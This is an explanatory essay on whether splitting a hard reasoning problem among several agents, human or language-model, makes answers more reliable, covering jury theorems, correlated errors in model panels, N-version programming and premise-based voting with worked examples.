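# Dividing a hard reasoning problem among several agents, and whether it makes the answer more reliable

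## What does it mean to divide a reasoning problem, and what counts as a reliable answer?

An agent is a person or an AI system that receives information, reasons about it and returns a judgment. One agent can work through a whole hard reasoning problem and revise its answer, or a team can divide the work and combine its members' outputs into one answer through a chair, a vote or some other rule. Courts, expert panels and research groups have divided reasoning among people for centuries. Software developers now divide it among AI systems, often assuming that more agents will make fewer mistakes.

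Suppose a regulator must decide whether a new drug is safe. The file contains the trial data, laboratory work on how the body breaks the drug down, and studies of dosage. A single reviewer reads everything. She notices that four patients in the trial suffered liver injury, too few to draw a conclusion from. She learns from the laboratory work that one liver enzyme clears the drug, so she returns to the patient records and finds that all four were also taking an antifungal medicine that blocks this enzyme. She then checks the dosage studies to see how high the drug's level in the blood would climb in such patients.

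A team might split the same file three ways. The statistician reports that liver injury was no more common than chance would explain, the pharmacologist that the body clears the drug by a familiar route, and the dosage expert that the recommended dose is safe in healthy volunteers. Each report is correct, and the chair approves the drug. Nobody mentions the antifungal, because finding the link required connecting all three parts of the file, and nobody had a reason to do that. But the team's statistician probably reads trial data better than the lone reviewer does, and the reviewer has nobody to object if she misreads the enzyme study on the first morning.

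### Four ways of dividing the work

Redundancy means giving the same question to several agents and combining their answers, as when three statisticians each analyse the whole trial and they adopt the majority view. Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones whose answers together answer the original. One person can do this alone by taking the smaller questions in turn. Specialisation gives different agents different parts or roles, ideally ones that suit their training. In mutual criticism, agents read one another's reasoning, object to it and respond to objections.

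Real teams mix these approaches. Christian List's *Collective Wisdom*, a philosophical study of when groups judge well, gives the example of a university committee that should grant tenure only to candidates who are excellent at both teaching and research. If all members vote on teaching and then on research, the committee combines decomposition with redundancy. If half of them assess only the teaching and half only the research, it adds specialisation, but fewer members vote on each question. List's formal models treat the members' judgments as fixed inputs to a rule, so the members never argue with each other. Criticism plays a larger part in the work on AI teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares several arrangements, including one in which agents debate in rounds and one in which a coordinating agent hands out sub-tasks and checks the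 results.

Some problems can't be usefully divided. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, set in the video game Minecraft, a single agent built a wall in three moves: looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the recipe lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything to do, and the messages between them were wasted effort.

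### Language models, and what makes two agents distinct

Most recent experiments on dividing reasoning use language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text will continue. They work in tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the process. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, which draw in information from earlier tokens. It then produces a probability for every token that might follow. The program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Because the choice is random, the same question can lead to different answers on different runs. Many models also produce reasoning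 tokens, which are rough working that the user may never see.

The context window is all the text that the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for users of its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. Anthropic says the window can hold up to a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words. A run of the model can draw only on its training and its context window, including whatever it fetches into that window with tools.

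Two agents can differ in their context, their evidence, their training or their incentives. Two reviewers who read the same drug file in separate rooms have separate contexts, so one reviewer's false start does not mislead the other. If one of them also has hospital records that the other lacks, they differ in evidence. A chemist and a physician differ in training, and a reviewer on the manufacturer's payroll has different incentives from one who works for a patients' group.

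Reports that share a source are easy to overcount as evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with three different and detailed arguments, but all of them rely on a single credit-rating report. In Bara's formal test, a new report Z adds nothing to the reports R already in hand if the conditional information it provides about the truth Θ, I(Θ; Z | R), is zero, however original the report sounds. Bara also ran an experiment with AI agents, in which the number of reports drawn from one source rose from 1 to 32. A method that treated those reports as independent produced estimates that were far too confident, and the share of its stated ranges that contained the true value fell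 from 94 to 26 per cent.

Two runs of one language model are a borderline case of two agents. They share the same training, gaps and habits, but each has its own context and its own random sampling of tokens. Philosophers who ask what counts as one AI have proposed the model, the hardware running it, and the "virtual instance", meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin count the virtual instance among the strongest candidates, and Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly ties the AI to a conversation's thread of memory. On either view, two separate runs are two agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, ask whether an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself should count as one agent or seventeen for the purposes of legal liability. They propose counting coherent bundles of beliefs and goals,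 but concede that such bundles are very hard to find in a swarm of copies.

Reliability depends on whether one agent can be right where the other is wrong. Two runs of the same model barely meet this condition. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two draws from one model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for draws from different models. It is reasonable to call two runs with separate contexts two agents, but the second is unlikely to add much that is new.

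### What reliability is, and what it is not

Reliability is the probability of a correct result on the kind of problem the system will actually meet. Engineers call the mix of demands that a system receives in use its operational profile, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI teams. In the study, three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for each substance. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with one hazard statement, but failed in 30 of 70 runs on substances with two or more. Its failure rate would be about 21 per cent on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) with equal shares of both kinds, but about 34 per cent if four in five queries concerned the harder kind, as Tunctürk and colleagues assumed for real use.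 They tested only nine substances, so the figures are rough, but any average benchmark score depends on the mix of problems that the test's designers chose.

Developers also quote the chance of at least one success in several tries, which makes an agent look more reliable than it is. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70 per cent of the time. That agent has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but a 34.3 per cent chance of succeeding in all three. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each.

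| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35 per cent of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, but that would matter to a user only if something could pick out a successful attempt. The last column shows that it solved more than one in ten tasks on all twenty attempts. If it had the same 51.7 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would do that on only about two tasks in a million. Its successes must therefore cluster heavily on certain tasks, so its average is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular one.

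Consistency is another distinct property. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly than the definition above, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety, and they deliberately exclude success rates. That is a sensible choice for engineers who want to know how a system behaves apart from how capable it is. But consistency is at best a clue to whether the drug is safe, and so is agreement within a team, since three reviewers can all be wrong together.

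A single probability of being right also does not distinguish accepting a false claim from failing to accept a true one. List separates positive reliability, the probability that an agent accepts a claim if it is true, from negative reliability, the probability that the agent does not accept it if it is false. A committee that approved every drug would have a positive reliability of 1 and a negative reliability of 0. If nine in ten drugs were safe, it would be right 90 per cent of the time. A committee with 0.85 on both measures would be right only 85 per cent of the time, but patients would prefer it because it would reject most of the unsafe drugs.

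The two measures differ when a conclusion depends on several premises, because requiring every premise to pass makes a reviewer less likely to accept a true conclusion and more likely to reject a false one. Suppose a drug is safe only if three premises, about the trial, the mechanism and the dosage, are all true, and a reviewer judges each correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. She recognises a safe drug with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. If exactly one premise is false, she accepts the drug only if she misses that fault and judges the other two premises correctly. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.081, so her negative reliability is about 0.92.

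### Chains of steps

The same multiplication applies to long arguments. If an argument has s steps, each correct with probability p independently of the rest, all of them are correct with probability p^s. When p is 0.99, that probability is 0.90 for ten steps and 0.37 for a hundred. Keeping it at 0.90 for a hundred steps requires an error rate of at most about one in 950 steps.

The formula underestimates how reliable some real arguments are. It assumes that every step is necessary and that nobody goes back to fix mistakes, but a reflective agent often notices that a result looks odd and finds the error. Errors may also cluster, because one misunderstanding can spoil twenty steps at once. For a given error rate per step, clustering leaves more arguments entirely free of error.

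Dividing an argument among agents adds places where it can fail, but it also produces pieces small enough to inspect. If ten agents work through the hundred steps in sequence, there are nine handoffs where results can be lost. If each handoff also succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance that everything goes right falls from 0.37 to 0.33. How much inspection helps depends on how good the checker is. If it finds and repairs nine in ten of the faulty steps and never damages a sound one, the error rate per step drops to one in a thousand, and the whole chain, including the unchecked handoffs, succeeds with probability 0.83.

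The step that combines the agents' answers can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues write the failure probability of a three-agent majority vote as θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ, where θ_V is the probability that the voting mechanism fails and Φ is the probability that at least two of the agents fail. If the mechanism fails on 5 per cent of cases, the team fails at least that often, even if every agent is perfect. Adding agents at the end of a process also cannot undo a mistake made at the start. For example, three chairing agents that read the same faulty laboratory report are no safer than one.

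### Matched budgets

If three reviewers spend a week each on the drug file and beat a single reviewer who had one week, the two extra weeks of work may explain the result just as well as the division of labour does. A fair comparison needs a matched budget, with the same amount of working time or computation for the team and the single agent. For language models, the natural unit is the token, since computation grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes, including hidden reasoning.

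Studies match the computation given to teams and single agents in different ways. Kim and colleagues capped the total number of rounds of reasoning and action, so each member of a team got proportionally fewer rounds than an agent working alone. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) instead holds the number of reasoning tokens equal. Under either rule, whatever a team uses for messages is no longer available for thinking about the problem. Neither rule counts elapsed time, where a team that works in parallel has an advantage. A single agent with a very large token allowance may also run out of context window before it can use all the tokens.

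## How much does it help to put the same question to several agents?

Putting the same question to several agents helps when one agent gets it wrong but the others get it right. If the final answer is chosen by majority vote, a formula gives the size of the benefit.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics of this in 1785. His theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Dietrich and List (2004) state its two assumptions in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Competence means that each juror has the same probability, above one half, of voting for the truth. Independence means that once the truth is fixed, knowing how some jurors voted does not help predict how the others will vote. If both hold, the probability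 that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n. Each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If three drug reviewers each judge correctly with probability 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is right with probability 0.896, so the vote cuts the error rate roughly in half, from 20 per cent to 10.4 per cent.

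Weaker voters need a larger group to reach the same accuracy. If each voter is right with probability p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648 for three voters, 0.753 for eleven and about 0.98 for a hundred and one. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With p = 0.4, the majority is right only 35 per cent of the time for three voters, and less often for larger groups. The same arithmetic applies whether the agents vote on a whole question or on one step of a long task.

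In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) defend the conclusion, often drawn from results of this kind, that larger groups are more reliable. They regard the further conclusion that huge groups are infallible as an artefact of unrealistic assumptions. They also argue that competence and independence are in tension.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Suppose that 90 per cent of questions are easy, and each agent gets them right 95 per cent of the time. The other 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because they invite a particular mistake, and each agent gets them right only 30 per cent of the time. Each agent's average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.885. Anyone who put that average into Condorcet's formula would expect the majority of eleven agents to be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

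| Voters | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions | Forecast from the average, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.300 | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.216 | 0.915 | 0.963 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.915 | 0.987 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.078 | 0.908 | 0.999 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 1 |

As a committee grows, its majority vote becomes more likely to match the answer most such agents would give. On a hard question, seven in ten agents would answer wrongly, so the committee's chance of failing approaches certainty as more agents are added. On easy questions, the first few voters provide nearly all the benefit. Beyond that, extra voters only make the committee less likely to get hard questions right by luck.

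Condorcet's two assumptions, competence and independence, never hold together here. On a question picked at random, the agents are competent, with an accuracy of 0.885, but they are not independent. If the first agent is wrong, the question is probably hard, and the chance that the second agent is also wrong rises from 0.115 to about 0.45. On one particular hard question, the agents' votes are independent, but each agent is no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

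Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general result for N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system adopts the output that most of the programs produce. They defined d(x) as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. To get the expected failure rate of a voting system, they used d(x) in the binomial formula as each program's chance of failing on x, then averaged the result over the inputs that the system receives in use. Programs written in complete isolation fail independently only if d(x) is the same for practically every input. The more d(x) varies, the further the programs' failures are from being independent, even if every program is very good.

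As the number of programs grows, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the programmers would fail, plus half the share on which exactly half would. In the example above, this limit is 10 per cent, the share of inputs that are hard. Eckhardt and Lee also showed that if no input would make more than half of the programmers fail, voting does at least as well, on average, as a single program. To show how much ignoring difficulty can exaggerate the benefit of voting, they used an invented but plausible distribution of d(x), in which one program fails on about two inputs in ten thousand. Five programs would reduce that rate about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold.

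### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

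Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them.

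By the published counts, voting would still have helped. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. In a randomly chosen trio, two or more programs would have failed together on about 37 cases in a million, so a vote of three would have been roughly 19 times as reliable as one program picked at random. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about one case in a million. Six programs were flawless, and a buyer who could have identified one of them would not have needed a vote. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than the theory predicts, and they warned that a single small application might not represent others.

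N-version programming was largely confined to safety-critical systems because it was expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest has revived because language models now write programs cheaply.

### Counting effective votes

Statisticians have a simple way to express what dependence costs. If n independent votes each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). That equals the variance of a smaller number of independent votes:

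effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of any size is equivalent to at most ten independent votes, and with a correlation of 0.4, at most two and a half. The small models' numerical estimates mentioned earlier had a correlation of 0.91 when they came from one model, so unlimited draws from it are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. Between different models the correlation was 0.59, which raises the limit to about 1.7.

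The formula describes the noise in an average, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority is right. In the example of easy and hard questions, ρ is about 0.37. Going from five voters to eleven raises the effective number of voters from 2.0 to 2.3, yet the committee's accuracy falls, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on questions that most agents get wrong.

### Panels of language models

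In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this measure to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

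The panel's vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, about the same as its best model (71.8 per cent) and better than the average model (about 67.5 per cent). On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 per cent on one and 91.2 to 88.7 per cent on the other. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy barely changed the results.

Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and it reached about 94 per cent on the main test. The simulation allowed for difficulty by sorting the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Their disagreement is only a crude measure of how hard an item is for a language model, so a good deal of the 22-point gap probably still reflects items that are hard for the models in general. Some of the "errors" may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But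 ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed.

A test on Colombian law gave a similar ordering. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The majority vote scored 0.843, compared with about 0.746 for the average model and 0.905 for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four models beat the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, as one would expect if all of them are prone to certain wrong answers.

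At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but each question had four options, so fifteen agents guessing at random would include at least one correct guess 98.7 per cent of the time. The figure therefore doesn't justify the inference by Manrique and colleagues that the collective "knows" the answer but voting fails to recover it. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, since they asked about a document that the models had not received. The comparison between the vote and the best model is better evidence, although it mixes the effects of shared mistakes and of including several weak voters.

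Removing the weak voters does not restore a large gain. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether solutions to problems were correct, and tried every jury of three drawn from the five best judges. The best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance even with nearly 65,000 judgments.

| Study | Average member | Majority vote | Best member |
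|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models, main test | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues, fifteen models | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best jury of three | 89.3% | 89.6% | 89.55% |

A user often does not know which model is best. In Kohli's study, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another, and identifying the best one required knowing the correct answers. A panel therefore partly protects against a bad choice. Someone who has already tested the candidates on the relevant kind of problem needs that protection less.

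### Requiring more than a majority

A simple majority is rarely the best rule if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A regulator who fears approving an unsafe drug can require four votes out of five, or all five. If each of five reviewers would pass a bad drug with probability 0.25, requiring unanimity lets it through about once in a thousand times when their mistakes are independent, but one time in four when they always make the same mistakes.

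Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured where real models fall between those extremes. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, in which the models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. They treated each vote as the result of a hidden score, with one part shared by all agents and one part specific to each agent. Scores from repeated runs of a single model were almost perfectly correlated, with a median correlation of 1.00. Pairs of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from different families still had correlations of about 0.6. These correlations between hidden scores are higher than the correlations between yes-or-no votes, so they are not the right values for the effective-votes formula.

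In Li and Hai's model, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a limit as the number of agents grows. If each agent is right with probability p and the agents' scores have correlation ρ, that limit is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents who are right 80 per cent of the time and a correlation of 0.6, adding agents can lower the error rate from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent, but no further.

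They then chose voting thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half, under several assumptions about which mistake is worse. Majority voting produced an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit those assumptions, while still treating the votes as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50, and allowing for the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from setting the threshold according to which mistake is worse, which requires no extra agents.

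### When the vote itself fails

The step that combines the answers is a single point of failure, and it failed in Tunctürk and colleagues' study of chemical hazard statements. Three models each read the page for each substance ten times, and a rule kept every hazard statement that at least two models reported. Because the models vote on each statement separately, the combined list can be right even when two models' lists are wrong, provided that those two models leave out different statements.

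| | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, which would help anyone who might otherwise have deployed Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It did not beat GPT-5-mini, which made no mistakes. The vote's one failure came on acetone, when a server error lost Gemini's answer. The fallback rule then required the two remaining models to agree, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B had left out a statement, so the rule discarded GPT-5-mini's correct, complete list. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the voting mechanism failed on 5 per cent of cases, the team would be hardly more reliable than Gemini alone.

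Nine substances are too few to settle how the vote compares with the best model. Repeated runs on the same page are far from independent, since all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance as one case, the plausible failure rates ranged from under 1 per cent to over 30 per cent for both the vote and GPT-5-mini. The two weaker models never failed on the same substance, but with so few failing substances, that would happen by chance more often than not.

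### Different models, evidence and methods

Defenders of redundancy can reply that these panels were too uniform, and that more varied agents would share fewer mistakes. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* supports this in theory. It extends Eckhardt and Lee's analysis to programs written by different methods, and shows that such diversity makes simultaneous failures less likely because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

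The limit on accuracy in the example rises if half the committee is a second kind of agent that finds a different 10 per cent of questions hard. On a question that is hard for the first kind, 30 per cent of the first kind and 95 per cent of the second are right. That makes 62.5 per cent of the votes correct, so a large enough committee gets every question right. If the two kinds find exactly the same questions hard, the limit stays at 0.90, and if half of their hard questions coincide, it is 0.95. The gain therefore depends on the agents finding different questions hard, which a difference in name or origin does not guarantee.

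Using several language models instead of repeated runs of one does help, as the drop in Li and Hai's correlations from near 1 to about 0.6 indicates. Choosing models from different developers adds little beyond that. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered more by ability than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. The mistakes that strong models still make may be increasingly the same ones.

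People may differ from one another more than these models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison is rough because the estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable and counts their majority answer as the right one. None of these studies tested a mixed panel of people and models.

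The case for giving agents different evidence is better reasoned but has less data to support it. Dietrich and List consider jurors who all see the same evidence. If the first ten jurors acquit a guilty defendant, the evidence is probably misleading, and the eleventh will probably acquit too. They prove that as such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches only the probability that the evidence would lead an ideal reader to the truth. If one drug file in twenty is misleading because a laboratory mixed up its samples, adding reviewers cannot make the panel right more than 95 per cent of the time. Results from a second laboratory could raise that limit. The AI panels described above could not test this, because all the members of each panel judged the same material.

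The benefit of using different methods has been tested only weakly. Agents that search for solutions in different ways may find answers the others would not consider, but Kohli varied only the instructions and the randomness of the models' answers. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness left the panel almost unchanged, equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered lowered this to 1.94. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make the nine judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

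## What is gained when different agents judge different premises?

A vote on a single question records the voters' answers but not their reasons. Most hard questions rest on simpler ones, so a committee can instead vote on the premises and work out the conclusion from the results. It can also give each premise to the members who know most about it. Either way, majorities on related questions can contradict one another, which a consistent person's judgments never do.

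### When majorities contradict one another

List describes three experts who advise a city on air pollution. They judge three claims: fine particles exceed a certain level (p); if they do, residents face a significantly higher risk of lung disease (if p then q); and residents face that higher risk (q).

| | p | if p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | True | True | True |
| Expert 2 | True | False | False |
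| Expert 3 | False | True | False |
| Majority | True | True | False |

Each expert's views are consistent. The second thinks the air is that dirty but denies the link to disease, and the third accepts the link but thinks the air is cleaner. Yet the majority accepts p, accepts that p leads to q, and rejects q. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Most judges may agree that there was a valid contract, and most may agree that the defendant's action would breach such a contract, while most also find the defendant not liable.

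In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List asks how often such clashes would occur. Suppose a conclusion is true only if two premises are both true, and each member of a large group is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on them. Both premises then win a majority about a quarter of the time. The conclusion almost never does, because only about one member in four accepts both premises, so the votes clash in about 25 per cent of cases. Under another way of counting, the figure is 12.5 per cent. Neither figure is a forecast, because real committees don't form their views at random.

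Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) presents a theorem that List proved with Philip Pettit. It applies to any group that must judge at least two propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negations of all these. It concerns rules that work for every combination of views that consistent members might hold, count all members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the members' judgments on that proposition. No such rule always produces a collective view that is complete, consistent, and includes everything that follows from it.

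Dietrich and List later proved a related result that doesn't require members to count equally. If the propositions are connected in the right way, as they are for the pollution panel, the only consistent rules that remain are to always adopt one particular person's judgments or to always adopt the opposite of that person's judgments.

A group must therefore relax one of the conditions. It could leave some questions open by accepting a proposition only if more than two-thirds of the members support it. The panel of pollution experts could then not accept "p", "if p then q" and "not q" together if each expert is consistent. Fewer than a third of the experts would reject each proposition, so at least one expert would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. But no proposition in the table has the support of more than two-thirds of the experts, so this panel would have no advice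 to give.

Simple majority judgments are also consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Discussion may move a group towards this pattern, but isn't guaranteed to.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

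The remaining option is to treat premises and conclusions differently. In the conclusion-based procedure, each member works through the whole argument privately and the group votes only on the conclusion. In the premise-based procedure, the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. The distributed premise-based procedure gives each premise to a different subgroup, which decides it by majority vote.

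The choice of procedure can change the verdict. The pollution panel would reject q if it voted on the conclusion and accept q if it voted on the premises. If Expert 1 alone judged p and Expert 2 alone judged the link, the panel would reject the link and therefore q.

Suppose again that a conclusion is true only if two premises are both true, and that each member judges each premise correctly with probability 0.65, independently of the other premise and the other members. When the conclusion is true, a member recognises this only by getting both premises right, which has probability 0.65², or 0.4225. Because this is below one half, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that larger committees are less likely to get the right answer by majority vote on the conclusion. If members vote on each premise separately, larger committees are more reliable, because each member judges a premise correctly more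 than half the time.

| Members | Chance of accepting a true conclusion, voting on the conclusion | Chance of accepting a true conclusion, voting on the premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 101 | 0.06 | over 0.99 |

Voting on the conclusion works better when the conclusion is false. If exactly one premise is false, eleven members who vote on the conclusion reject it with probability 0.98, compared with 0.87 if they vote on the premises. A regulator who fears approving an unsafe drug far more than delaying a safe one might prefer a vote on the conclusion.

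With two premises, the collapse in the table occurs only if members are right about each premise less than 71 per cent of the time (roughly the square root of one half). The threshold rises to 79 per cent for three premises, 84 per cent for four and 93 per cent for ten. A large committee of good judges can therefore reject nearly every sound argument with many premises if its members vote only on the conclusion. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, under a rule based on median judgments, large groups become practically infallible on many connected issues at once. But the theorem assumes that members are competent on every issue, and members who are right about each premise only 65 per cent of the time do not meet that assumption, because they recognise a true conclusion less than half the time.

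### Twenty generalists or two groups of ten specialists

Dividing the premises among subgroups makes the group's answer more reliable if the gain in accuracy from specialising outweighs the loss of votes on each premise. List gives an example with twenty people and two premises. If everyone judges both premises, each person is right about each premise with probability 0.6. If ten people specialise in each premise, each person is right about their own premise with probability 0.7.

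The generalists' majority is right about a premise if at least eleven of the twenty are right, which has a binomial probability of 0.7553. A group of ten specialists needs at least six correct votes, which has a probability of 0.8497. If mistakes on the two premises are independent, squaring each probability gives that arrangement's chance of getting both premises right.

| | Each premise | Both premises |
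|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Twenty generalists | 0.7553 | 0.57 |
| Two groups of ten specialists | 0.8497 | 0.72 |

These figures count a tied vote as a failure. If the groups broke ties by tossing a coin, the chance of getting both premises right would be 0.66 for the generalists and 0.81 for the specialists, so the specialists would still do better.

Voting accounts for more of the gain than specialisation. One person who was right about each premise with probability 0.7 would get both right with probability 0.49, compared with 0.36 for a generalist. If ten such people vote on each premise, the probability rises to 0.72. The budgets are also equal if the specialists reach 0.7 simply by spending on one premise the time that generalists split between two. If they need years of extra training, the headcount understates their cost.

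List also calculates how accurate specialists must be for the division to pay.

| Generalists' accuracy | Two premises, 50 people | Three premises, 51 people | Four premises, 52 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5281 | 0.5343 | 0.5394 |
| 0.60 | 0.6393 | 0.6682 | 0.6915 |
| 0.75 | 0.8315 | 0.8776 | 0.9098 |

When accuracy is close to one half, splitting a group into specialised subgroups helps only if specialising multiplies the margin above one half by roughly the square root of the number of subgroups, because chance fluctuations in a vote shrink with the square root of the number of voters. A four-way split therefore requires the margin to double, for example from 0.02 to about 0.04, which is a small improvement in accuracy. Good generalists would have to improve more. If they are right 75 per cent of the time, a four-way split helps only if specialising cuts their error rate from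 25 per cent to about 9 per cent.

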